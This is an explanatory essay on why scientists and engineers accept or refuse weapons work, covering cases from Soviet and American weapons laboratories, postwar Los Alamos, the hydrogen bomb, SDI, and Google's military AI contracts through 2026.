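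Deborah Yarsike Ball, a security analyst at Livermore, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber asked Russian scientists whether they would consider working in a "rogue" state, a term American officials used for hostile governments seeking weapons of mass destruction. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reports that about a fifth would. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, a summary of a lecture Ball gave in December 2004, gives more detail.

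The survey covered more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty institutes. Their fields could be useful for weapons, but the sample left out the warhead designers at Sarov and Snezhinsk because Russia's atomic energy ministry would not let the survey team into its own institutes. The key question was whether the scientists would consider moving to a country such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. Saying yes did not mean agreeing to build a weapon, because a biologist might have pictured a university post. It is also easier to say that you would consider a job than to move your family abroad for it.

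Twenty-one percent said they would consider it. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less likely to. Those who had done weapons-related research were as likely as the others to consider it, so weapons work had apparently not made them more loyal or more willing to sell their skills. Most respondents said they felt responsible for how others used their research, and most approved of controls on weapons researchers who wanted to work abroad.

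Half the sample had received grants that the United States and its allies offered partly to keep Russian scientists at home. Of the recipients, 12 percent would consider such a move, compared with 25 percent of those who had not received a grant. These figures are best treated as approximate, because they imply an overall rate of about 18.5 percent rather than 21. Ball concluded that "the programs work."

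That may be right, but the comparison cannot prove it. Western funders probably chose the better scientists, who had better prospects and less reason to think about North Korea. Scientists with friends and sympathies in the West may also have been more likely to apply. It would be fairer to compare grant recipients with rejected applicants, but the rejected applicants made up only 12 percent of the sample, or about 70 people. The State Department program being evaluated also paid for the survey. Even so, the result fits what happened in the closed cities, where a little money for interesting civilian work could make it much easier to stay.

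### Becoming a weapons designer at Livermore

American weapons scientists' pay never collapsed, and they could leave for universities or private companies, so their reasons for staying are easier to separate from financial need. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied them at Livermore at the end of the Cold War.

Gusterson had been an antinuclear activist who expected to die in a nuclear war. According to MIT News, a debate with a Livermore scientist at a high school began to change his mind, because the scientist believed passionately that the work was "important and honorable". Gusterson moved to Livermore three years later, in 1987. He stayed for two and a half years, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997).

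The study had to rely on interviews because of the laboratory's secrecy, as Yee (1998) points out in a review of the resulting book, *Nuclear Rites*. It also included interviews with activists who protested at the gates. The book ends with fourteen pages of comments by nine of the people it describes, including laboratory workers, church leaders and activists.

The scientists did not share one political outlook. In *Nuclear Rites*, Gusterson found that many were Christians convinced that their work was moral, and that a number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War and disliked the policies of Presidents Reagan and Bush. The presence of these liberals suggests that enthusiasm for the arms race was not the main reason scientists joined.

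Many recruits chose Livermore for reasons that had little to do with weapons. They compared it with a university, where they would have to compete for grants and tenure, and with industry, where the work might be dull. The laboratory offered difficult physics, some of the world's best computers and a secure job in a pleasant part of California. People could accept a job there before they had thought much about nuclear strategy.

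The scientists then had to wait for a Q clearance, which gives access to secret information about nuclear weapons. Investigators looked into their finances, friends and past behavior, often for months, while the scientists worked outside the classified areas. Yee explains that Gusterson treated this as a rite of passage, like the ceremonies that mark the start of adulthood in other societies. Scientists who came through it had been judged trustworthy and could now see what the others were doing.

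Secrecy drew the scientists closer together. They could not discuss their work with their spouses, so only colleagues could understand a success or sympathize with a failure. A newcomer who had doubts would mostly hear answers from people who had already made up their minds about the work.

No university taught warhead design, so new scientists learned it on the job from experienced designers. The most important lessons came from nuclear tests. A team might spend many months preparing a device, which workers lowered into a deep shaft in the Nevada desert. If it exploded as predicted, the designer gained the respect of the only people able to judge the work. According to Yee, Gusterson saw the tests as both a way to develop weapons and a kind of ritual through which people became full members of the group. Each success also made the scientists more confident that they could control the weapons.

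Laboratory culture kept attention on machines and away from what the weapons would do to human bodies, which Gusterson thought helped people become comfortable with the work. By the time someone had designed several devices, weapons that might once have seemed frightening had become familiar technical problems. Newcomers became committed in small steps, and nobody had to deceive them about what they were making.

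### The scientists' own case, and the case against Gusterson's

The scientists had their own moral argument for the work. They reasoned that other countries had nuclear weapons and would not give them up. Those countries' leaders would not attack if they were certain the United States could strike back, and they could be certain only if American weapons were reliable. In the scientists' view, a good designer therefore made nuclear war less likely, and the weapons served their purpose as long as nobody used them. Elected leaders, not physicists, would decide whether to use them.

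Anyone who accepts this argument for deterrence has a reason to stay even when the work is boring, because leaving could make the world more dangerous. Critics answered that deterrence might fail through an accident or a false alarm, and that some new weapons could tempt one side to strike first. The disagreement also divided churches. In 1986 the bishops of the United Methodist Church declared that the church could no longer bless nuclear deterrence. Yee notes that the churches in Livermore took a very different position from their national organizations.

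Gusterson explains how people came to believe in deterrence, but this does not establish whether they were right. Protesters also learned their beliefs from friends, meetings and shared rituals, and Gusterson concluded that protesters and weapons scientists were alike in surprising ways. A Livermore physicist could fairly say that the argument for deterrence had persuaded him, and that nobody would dismiss a belief in climate change because of how climate scientists form friendships.

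It is also hard to know how much the laboratory changed people. Gusterson mostly spoke to scientists who had stayed. If those who disliked the work had turned down the job or resigned after a year, the rest would look committed even if the laboratory had changed nobody's mind. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to interview people when they arrived and again years later, including those who had left. Asking them to recall their earlier views would not be enough, because someone who now believes in deterrence may forget having once had doubts. The liberals are the best evidence that the laboratory did change people, though some of them may have believed in deterrence all along while opposing the war in Vietnam.

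Calling tests rituals can make them sound less practical than they were. Designers needed data, and in the 1980s their computers could not replace a real explosion. The same test could also raise a young designer's standing.

### When the enemy disappeared and the money stayed

The end of the Cold War took away the American weapons laboratories' main enemy, and in 1992 the United States stopped nuclear testing, the experience that had made their scientists into weapons designers. Gusterson told Dreifus (2002), in *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*, that he went on to study how scientists at Livermore and Los Alamos adjusted to both changes. Russian weapons scientists, by contrast, had lost their pay.

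The American weapons workforce shrank from 55,000 in the mid-1980s to about 25,000 by the late 1990s, largely because the government closed plants and cut programs. At Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, many of the most experienced engineers left, more people resigned than in the past, and the laboratory hired fewer recent graduates. Bukharin notes that the laboratories had to compete with private companies for computing and materials specialists, and that stricter security after allegations of Chinese spying could make hiring even harder.

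The government responded with the Stockpile Stewardship program, which uses experiments and computer simulations to check that aging warheads still work. Officials defended its scientific work partly as a way to attract and keep good people by giving them challenging problems and excellent equipment. Opponents called the program unnecessary and too expensive, and some objected to keeping any team able to design new warheads. Neither side expected patriotism or belief in deterrence to keep the laboratories staffed without interesting work.

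Material conditions seem to matter most when people decide whether to come. The Soviet closed cities recruited well while they offered better food and housing than anywhere nearby, and hardly at all once they no longer did. The same benefits can also explain much of why plant workers with few other choices stayed. *Personal reflections on Plutopia*, by the reviews editor of Physics World, describes the editor's father, who worked for an American defense contractor for 39 years in a nearly windowless building contaminated with beryllium dust. His job gave the family long holidays and good health insurance, which may have saved the editor's life as a teenager.

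Belonging and belief explain more about people who had already spent years in these places. They help explain why many Russian specialists kept working for almost nothing, and why American designers with other options did not leave as soon as the Soviet Union collapsed. But long service also makes other jobs harder to get, so nobody can say how many stayed out of conviction and how many because it was too late to start again. Young people have neither reason to stay. In Lesnoy, openDemocracy's reporter met Liza Sharova, a promising sixteen-year-old skater, who agreed that the city was quiet and peaceful but planned to study programming in Moscow and settle there.

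## Why did American scientists refuse weapons work in peacetime?

In peacetime, American scientists could refuse weapons work without letting their country down in a war, and after 1945 universities were competing to hire them. Thousands refused between 1945 and 1986. Their reasons changed from one episode to the next, and so did what would have won them back.

### The exodus from Los Alamos

The eight men who ran the technical divisions at Los Alamos when the war ended had all left by 8 February 1946. Truslow and Smith (1961) list the dates in *Manhattan District History, Project Y, The Los Alamos Project*, an official account they wrote in 1946 and 1947. Enrico Fermi left on 31 December 1945, Hans Bethe left two days later, and Robert Wilson was the last to go. Oppenheimer had already handed over the laboratory to Norris Bradbury, a Stanford physicist and naval officer, who agreed to run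 it for six months but stayed for 25 years.

Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* puts the staff at 3,000 at the wartime peak and about 1,000 by October 1945. That date looks too early, because Bradbury told colleagues on 1 October that about 3,000 people still worked in technical jobs. The laboratory had about 1,200 employees in 1946, according to its magazine, *Los Alamos Science* (1983). Much of the decline had nothing to do with refusal. The Army was about to discharge some 1,600 enlisted men, and Bradbury planned to cut the staff to a third of its size because the town had too few houses for civilians with families.

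The Theoretical Division is a better guide to what the physicists wanted. In *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, written in 1954, Bethe (1989) reports that the division shrank from more than thirty scientists to eight. He says the scientists felt that, like the soldiers, they had done their duty and could go back to pure science and teaching. They preferred open research to secret work, and in 1946 they saw no obvious need for a large weapons effort.

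Bethe does not mention moral objections to the work, but he was writing in the year of Oppenheimer's security hearing, a bad time for a physicist to voice them. Truslow and Smith, writing much closer to the events, say that some senior people left with strong convictions about secret work and weapons research, but that a larger number accepted that the work had to go on.

Senior physicists lost little by leaving weapons work. In *Hans Bethe*, an interview by Weiner (1972), Bethe describes building up a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell, staffed almost entirely from Los Alamos. When Columbia tried to hire him, he got Cornell to pay for a research associate as one of his conditions for staying. The Navy's research office financed the laboratory's particle accelerator. These physicists had given up secret weapons work but were happy to take military money for basic research.

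Bradbury had to retain staff who were free to leave. In his October talk he told senior staff that "the argument of duty or patriotism can no longer be used". The laboratory now had to compete with employers that offered publishable work and a less isolated life. He proposed better pay and basic research only loosely connected to weapons, and he suggested that another test explosion "might even be FUN".

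New salary scales came in February 1946. The same month, the town's water pipes froze for weeks, and more families left. In May Bradbury announced that from September the laboratory would no longer pay for departing employees' travel home, which forced the undecided to choose. Bartman (2024), in *Norris Bradbury, the man who made Los Alamos*, estimates that about 1,400 stayed. Some turned down higher pay elsewhere. Truslow and Smith say people stayed because they found the work interesting, believed the country needed it, felt loyal to the place where many had begun their careers, and liked the beauty of the surrounding landscape.

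Those who stayed and some new recruits prepared the bombs for two tests at Bikini Atoll that summer. The tests were unpopular with scientists, and the laboratory had to pay a premium to staff them. Many of those who had left came back later as consultants. Bethe says the Soviet Union's refusal to accept international control of atomic energy changed their minds as much as anything did.

### Norbert Wiener's letter

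Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, refused on moral grounds. During the war he had written a technical paper for the government, and afterwards a researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a copy. Wiener published his refusal in *The Atlantic Monthly* as *A Scientist Rebels* (1947).

The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that after Hiroshima nobody could assume that sharing scientific information was innocent. He argued that guided missiles could only "kill foreign civilians indiscriminately" and would do nothing to protect Americans. In his view, the scientists who built the atomic bomb had given unlimited power to the people they trusted least with it. He refused to share his earlier work, and he did not expect to publish anything that might do "damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

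Wiener admitted that his protest was a formality, since the company could get the paper from the government. He was glad that the paper was hard to find, because the request gave him a chance to raise the issue in public. In *Pure Science*, an article for the socialist newspaper *Labor Action*, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honorable but of limited use. He thought Wiener's critics had lower moral standards but reasoned more consistently.

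Wiener resolved to have nothing more to do with government or industry, according to *Norbert Wiener* in The New York Review of Books. As a famous professor he could live by that rule, but the engineer who had asked for the paper would have had to change jobs to do the same.

### The hydrogen bomb

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, made plans for a hydrogen bomb, in which an atomic bomb sets off nuclear fusion, more urgent. The physicist Edward Teller had suggested the idea in 1942 and now wanted a full-scale program. In October the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to start one. None of the eight members present supported an all-out effort.

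Some of their reasons were technical. The General Advisory Committee (1949) explained that the hydrogen bomb would almost certainly need tritium, a form of hydrogen that the country would have to make in reactors. Calculations could not settle whether the fuel would ignite, so the only way to find out was to build and explode a bomb, perhaps many of them. It was also unclear whether the new weapon would destroy a larger area per dollar than existing ones. Still, the members thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years.

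They objected on moral grounds to the weapon's explosive power. If designers could get the fuel to ignite, they could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding more fuel. One bomb might devastate hundreds of square miles, so nobody could use it on military targets alone. Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that the country should never produce it. They argued that if the Soviet Union built one and used it, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its atomic bombs.

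Fermi and Isidor Rabi went further, calling the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the President to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and thought instruments would probably detect any test that broke the pledge.

None of the eight objected to weapons work in general. In the same report, they asked for more effort on battlefield atomic weapons and for studies of how to produce more fissionable material.

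President Truman overruled them in January 1950. That summer Fermi worked on calculations for the weapon he had called evil, and he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found new problems with it.

Bethe took a similar path. When Teller asked him in October 1949 to return to Los Alamos full-time, he had "the greatest misgivings" and refused. He visited in April 1950 to defend the committee's view and met "almost universal hostility". After the Korean War began in June, he agreed to join, according to a profile by Los Alamos National Laboratory. He later said he had hoped to prove that nobody could make a hydrogen bomb, which would have made both sides safer.

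This was a reasonable hope in 1950, because Ulam had found that Teller's design would need an enormous amount of tritium. But in the spring of 1951 Teller and Ulam found a design that would work, using energy from an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel before igniting it. Bethe stayed involved, spending two weeks at Los Alamos that June and returning in early 1952 while the staff solved the remaining theoretical problems.

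He thought the only valid reason to build a hydrogen bomb was that the Soviet Union might get one, and a design that worked for Americans would work for Russians too. This argument can explain why he helped once the bomb was possible, which his wish to prove it impossible cannot. The physics may also have drawn him in. He wrote that the new idea had surprised him about as much as the discovery of fission had surprised physicists in 1939.

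Los Alamos had little trouble finding people to work on the hydrogen bomb. Its Theoretical Division grew from 22 scientists to 35 during 1950 and to more than 50 by 1954. John Wheeler, who had worked at Hanford during the war, led a supporting group at Princeton. Bethe credits the growth to the universities' large postwar physics courses, so the physicists who left Los Alamos in 1946 to teach had helped train the people who built the hydrogen bomb, which was first tested at full scale on 1 November 1952.

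Bethe's refusal did not harm his career, but Oppenheimer, who had advised against the hydrogen bomb, lost his security clearance in 1954 on charges that included his opposition to it.

### "Technically sweet"

At his 1954 hearing, Oppenheimer had to explain why he had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and accepted it in 1951. "When you see something that is technically sweet," he said, "you go ahead and do it." Scientists, he said, argued about what to do with it only after they had succeeded. He added that he could hardly imagine the committee taking the same tone in 1949 if it had known what it knew by early 1951.

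The new design of 1951 did not answer the committee's moral objection. It brought a weapon of unlimited power closer, so anyone who opposed the bomb mainly because it could serve genocide should have opposed it harder. By his own account, Oppenheimer's opposition had depended heavily on the bomb being poorly engineered, and a beautiful solution was enough to make him postpone the moral question.

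But Oppenheimer was describing how scientists behave, not saying that they were right or that anyone should use the bomb. He also had good reason to stress engineering, because his accusers treated his opposition as a sign of disloyalty. He did not take this defense as far as he could have. When the government's lawyer asked whether his 1949 statement had opposed only a crash program, he answered, "No. It opposed the program," according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*.

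Oppenheimer seems to have been torn even before the committee met. On 21 October 1949 he wrote to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", the hydrogen bomb, but that relying on it to save the country and the peace seemed full of dangers. He also did not speak for everyone who had signed. In testimony collected in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002), Fermi said his view had been that "one should try to outlaw the thing before it was born".

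### MIT and the research stoppage of 1969

By the late 1960s MIT was one of the country's larger military contractors. In 1967 it held about $95 million in Pentagon contracts, nearly half of them classified. Much of the work took place at its Lincoln Laboratory and its Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for missiles and the Apollo spacecraft.

In December 1968, fifty senior professors, including the heads of the physics, chemistry and biology departments, signed a statement on the misuse of science. They wrote that the government's actions in Vietnam had "shaken our confidence in its ability to make wise and humane decisions" (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Founding Document*, 1968). The physicist Kurt Gottfried had reworked a student draft so that senior colleagues might accept it. In EBSCO's *Union of Concerned Scientists Is Founded*, he recalls that the statement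 resonated because the war was going so badly, President Johnson had decided to deploy an antimissile system, and Richard Nixon had just won the presidency.

The students wanted a research "strike", but some faculty thought the word too confrontational, and the two sides settled on a one-day "research stoppage" on 4 March 1969, as Inside Higher Ed recounts. The students organized through the Science Action Coordinating Committee, which hoped to turn scientists into a counterweight to the military-industrial complex. The professors formed the Union of Concerned Scientists and persuaded the administration to endorse a day of talks. A review on the history site Bunk calls this the most palatable form of protest the faculty could think of.

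Joining the protest at M.I.T. meant losing a day's research, with the university's approval. Even so, The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Ignores Protest at M.I.T* predicted that few Harvard researchers would join. It also described the Sentinel antimissile system as the protest's main target. Vietnam had made the protesting scientists distrust the government, but many of them were also objecting to a particular weapon, as the advisers had in 1949.

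The larger dispute in 1969 was over MIT's laboratories. In October Charles Stark Draper, who founded the Instrumentation Laboratory, retired as its director after challenging MIT's new policy on war research, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (1969). In November about a thousand demonstrators marched through the main building chanting "end war research". The faculty met the same morning and reaffirmed its support for MIT's president, and about fifty political scientists and students held a "vigil for free speech" outside the Center for International Studies (The Harvard Crimson, 1969).

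In 1970 MIT announced that it would give up the Instrumentation Laboratory, by then named after Draper. The laboratory became an independent company in 1973 and went on designing missile guidance systems, while MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory. The protesters had got the university out of some of its weapons work, but there is little sign that the engineers doing that work had wanted to stop.

### The pledge against "Star Wars"

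President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in 1983 to destroy nuclear missiles in flight, and critics called it Star Wars. In the spring of 1985, the program's managers began recruiting university researchers. They received about 3,000 inquiries and described the response as overwhelming. This helped provoke physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois to organize a refusal.

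Scientists who signed a pledge against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), reprinted by the American Physical Society, called the program "ill conceived and dangerous". They argued that anyone who took part would lend a university's name to "a program of dubious scientific validity" while its supporters were trying to win over Congress. They promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and encouraged others to do the same. The pledge covered only SDI, so signers could still take other money from the Pentagon.

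Physics Today reported that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed by 13 May 1986, including majorities in 59 physics departments. That October, a *Christian Science Monitor* story, quoted alongside UC Berkeley CS Division's *Statement on Star Wars* (1985), gave the organizers' total as nearly 7,000, which they said included nearly 60 percent of the combined faculties of 20 top physics departments. At Princeton, 42 of the 56 faculty and senior researchers in physics had signed by October 1985.

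Many signers gave up no funding, because they worked in fields that SDI would never have paid for. Others expected to lose money. *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*, an October 1985 newspaper report, quotes one scientist as saying that turning down the funds "probably will hurt" individual researchers. Scientists who only objected to taking the money could have declined it quietly, as the American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public* points out. The signers wanted Congress and the public to know what scientists thought.

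Most of the signers' public arguments were technical. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate at Princeton, called the scheme "hare-brained nonsense". Sheldon Glashow of Harvard, another laureate, told Physics Today that physicists took the idea of a foolproof defense as an insult to their scientific judgment more than to their morals. The signers also called the program dangerous, which was consistent with doubting that it would work, because a failed shield might still frighten the Soviet Union into building more missiles to get through it.

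### David Parnas resigns

In May 1985 the SDI office invited David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, to join a panel of nine experts on the computers that would run the defense. The work paid $1,000 a day, but he resigned on 28 June and sent 17 pages of memoranda with his resignation, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985).

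Parnas had no general objection to military work. He was an American citizen with a security clearance and had consulted for the Naval Research Laboratory since 1972. When he published his memoranda in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he wrote that his conclusions did not rest on political or policy judgments.

His argument begins with a difference between software and other engineering. A bridge that holds under a light load and a heavy one will normally hold under the loads in between. A computer program, however, can be in a vast number of states, and it may fail in one that nobody has tried. Programmers therefore come to trust large programs by using them, finding the errors and correcting them.

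A missile defense could not go through this process. Its designers would not know beforehand what missiles, decoys and countermeasures they would face, and they could not test it with a realistic nuclear attack. Its first real use would be in a battle too short for anyone to repair the program. Parnas also doubted that better programming languages, artificial intelligence or mathematical proofs of correctness would solve these problems. He concluded that someone might build a system that happened to work, but nobody could justifiably trust it. The United States would then have to keep its nuclear missiles, and the Soviet Union would still have to plan for the chance that the defense worked.

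The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* reports that colleagues on the panel thought the consultant had acted too hastily, since their job was to find such problems and try to solve them. Other computer scientists argued that he had shown the task to be hard but not impossible, and that testing methods might also improve. The panel continued without him and concluded that the software was feasible if designers divided the defense into parts that did not depend on tight central control.

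Parnas's critics were right that he had not proved the system impossible, but he did not need to, because a country that gave up its missiles in favor of a shield would have to know beforehand that the shield worked. His resignation is also better evidence of motive than most signatures on the pledge, because he had already accepted the job, gave up the fee and explained his reasons at once. *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, a 1987 interview, reports that he felt the public was being misled and did not want to take part in a fraud.

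### Those who took the money

SDI's supporters also made a moral case, that it was better to protect people from nuclear attack than to threaten the other side with retaliation. Physics Today reported that about ninety scientists signed a statement calling it "unscientific and unwise" to oppose the program so early. The signers, who included Wheeler and Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, reasoned that research was the way to find out whether such a defense could work.

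According to The Scientist's *So They Say*, SDI also offered scientists some of the hardest problems in physics, a clear conscience, and more money than they had seen since Apollo. Even so, Peter Hagelstein, the main inventor of the X-ray laser that helped inspire SDI, left Livermore. He sold his house, called in sick with the flu, and went into hiding.

Scientists could also dislike the program and still defend a colleague's right to take its money. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina was deeply worried about SDI's goals but warned against pressing other researchers to refuse the money. Siekevitz replied in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom* that the government also applied political pressure when it decided what to fund, and that scientists were free to resist that pressure and tell others why.

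### What might have brought them back

The four reasons for refusing differ in what should have ended the refusal.

| Reason for refusing | What should end it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The emergency is over | A new emergency | Many wartime staff returned part-time as relations with the Soviet Union worsened, and Bethe joined the hydrogen bomb project after war began in Korea |
| The weapon is immoral | A change in the moral case, but not a better design | Wiener stayed away from military work, while Oppenheimer stopped objecting when the design improved |
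| The government is waging a bad war | Peace, or a government people trust | The MIT case cannot tell us, because the university gave up one laboratory and most of the engineers had never refused |
| The system cannot work | A design that works | Teller and Ulam found one for the hydrogen bomb, but nobody produced one for SDI |

Technical objections carry the most weight with officials because scientists make them as experts, but they are also the easiest to overturn. The advisers of 1949 gave both technical and non-technical reasons, and when the technical one failed, the chairman gave up the other too. If someone had solved Parnas's problem in 1986, the physicists who thought SDI merely foolish would have had no reason to refuse, while those who thought it dangerous might have objected more strongly.

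The same people also took the same sides for decades. Bethe left Los Alamos in 1946, at first refused to work on the hydrogen bomb, and in 1985 opposed SDI as unworkable and likely to feed the arms race. Wheeler worked at Hanford, then on the hydrogen bomb, and later signed the statement in favor of SDI. Their reasons differed from program to program, but their general view of how weapons affect the chance of war seems to have changed much less.

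## Why did Google's employees win over Project Maven in 2018 but not over classified AI in 2026?

The physicists who refused Strategic Defense Initiative money in 1985 knew what the program was and could decide whether to apply. Google's engineers had less warning in 2018, because most of them heard about the company's military contract only after it was signed. But Google was a contractor rather than a state laboratory, so its staff needed no clearance to learn about the contract and could resign and find other work. They persuaded Google to give up the contract, but failed to stop a much broader one in 2026.

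### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Engineers trained software on labeled footage to flag objects such as vehicles and buildings for a human to check. Google supplied image-recognition tools and some engineering help. Its managers called the work non-offensive and said it would spare analysts tedium and might save lives. But the military also used such footage to find targets, as the reporter Beatrice Nolan (2026) points out in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

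Few employees knew about Project Maven until an engineer, Liz Fong-Jones, drew attention to it in an internal blog post, according to an account published by the AI Now Institute. Many engineers feared that the military would use the technology to choose whom to kill. Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google, also worried about the precedent. If Google could do this without any dissent from its staff, she said, "we would have crossed a significant line."

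About 4,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that began by saying Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel Project Maven and to promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. According to people at the meeting, she said the backlash had been terrible for the company. Executives seldom admit that a protest has influenced them, so her remark is good evidence that the employees changed the decision.

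Giving up Maven cost Google little at first. Greene had told employees that the contract was worth only $9 million, though managers hoped it would lead to much larger ones. Engineers also made those larger contracts harder to win. Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that nine had refused to build an "air gap", which would have separated one customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed this security feature to bid for the most sensitive military work.

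A week after Greene's announcement, Google published a set of AI principles. The main promises, quoted in Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, were that Google would not build AI for weapons meant mainly to injure people or to help others injure them, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Pichai added that Google would go on working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. That October the company dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles and that it lacked some of the required government certifications.

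The protesters did not get everything they asked for. Google worked on Maven until the contract ran out, and the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. The principles still allowed most kinds of military work. Google's managers had written them and could change them without asking the staff.

### Google drops the weapons pledge

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a contract worth more than a billion dollars to provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government, including its military. Employees protested for years, and in 2024 Google fired 28 of them after sit-ins at its offices, according to Creative Collaboration's *Google DeepMind workers vote to unionise after classified Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Employees who signed the Maven letter in 2018 had faced no such visible penalty.

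On 4 February 2025 Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, announced the change with another executive. They argued that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together, including on national security. Google would now go ahead with a project when its likely benefits substantially outweighed the foreseeable risks.

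A case-by-case test has some advantages over a fixed list. Google wrote the old list before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and someone who opposed weapons work in 2018 might reasonably think differently about helping a country defend itself. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has broken a promise to weigh costs and benefits. Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, argues that people adopt a principle beforehand so they can't talk themselves out of it later. He also objects that Hassabis kept telling staff the principles had not changed.

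The reversal mattered more at DeepMind than elsewhere in Google. When its founders sold the laboratory to Google in 2014, they obtained a promise that nobody would use the laboratory's AI for military purposes. In 2018 Hassabis, his co-founders and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, signed a public pledge never to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Some researchers had joined DeepMind partly because of its reputation for avoiding military work.

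### The Pentagon's terms and Anthropic's refusal

In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). In January 2026 it gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful purpose" terms, which let the government use a model for anything the law allows and give the developer no veto.

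Officials compared the developers' limits to an aircraft maker telling the military which missions it could fly. Platformer calls the comparison reasonable at first sight, since a private company has no democratic mandate to overrule the armed forces, but adds that the United States has almost no federal law on military AI. No statute covers autonomous weapons, and no regulation sets standards for surveillance that uses AI, so a promise to stay within the law rules out very little.

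Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already worked for the military and wanted to continue, but it would not let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In late February, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth gave the company until Friday the 27th to drop those limits. If it refused, he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that can compel companies to supply the government. He might also declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

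Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. Hegseth first said that military contractors must stop using Claude entirely, then limited this to their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic sued under two laws, and the courts have disagreed. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in November, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

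OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement on the day of Anthropic's deadline. It said it had kept the same two limits, but some analysts found large loopholes in the wording. Customers boycotted ChatGPT and employees objected. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of the robotics team, resigned on "principle". According to Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and began amending it. xAI also accepted the Pentagon's terms.

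### Google signs

Google signed on Monday 27 April 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that it did so hours after more than 600 employees had publicly asked Pichai to refuse. They wanted Google to stay out of all classified work. According to Gizmodo, their objection included lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance but went beyond them. The number of signers later rose to about 1,000.

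Under the agreement, the Pentagon may use Google's Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. The agreement states that Gemini is not meant for mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, and "should not be used for" either. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI, said Google must also remove technical safeguards if they prevent a lawful use the government wants. He thought OpenAI's contract gave a firmer guarantee about some kinds of surveillance, but OpenAI had published only part of the contract, and the rest might weaken that guarantee.

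Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, said he was "incredibly ashamed". He stayed and kept criticizing the company in public. In May DeepMind staff in Britain voted to unionize. They wanted Google to end its military AI work, restore the weapons pledge and set up an independent ethics body. Of those who voted, 98 percent were in favor, but this does not show how many of their colleagues agreed. Gizmodo quoted one worker who joined the union out of fear that governments would use AI "to empower authoritarianism" at home and abroad.

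Few people resigned. When Turner published his account in the summer, he knew of only one other person who had left over the agreement. This was René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, who said management had lost its moral compass. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, followed in October. Others may have left without giving a reason.

Fortune (2026) reported in August that Jeff Dean was leaving Google after 27 years, just as Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind. His departure honored the pledge he had signed in 2018, but nobody has shown that he left because of the Pentagon agreement.

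### What Alex Turner tried

Turner's first concern was immigration enforcement, not the Pentagon. In January 2026 federal immigration officers killed two people, and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. Employees had already petitioned against those sales, and Google had ignored them. He concluded that even a hundred ordinary research engineers could quit without changing anything, because a few very hard-to-replace people mattered much more to the company, so he decided to concentrate on Dean.

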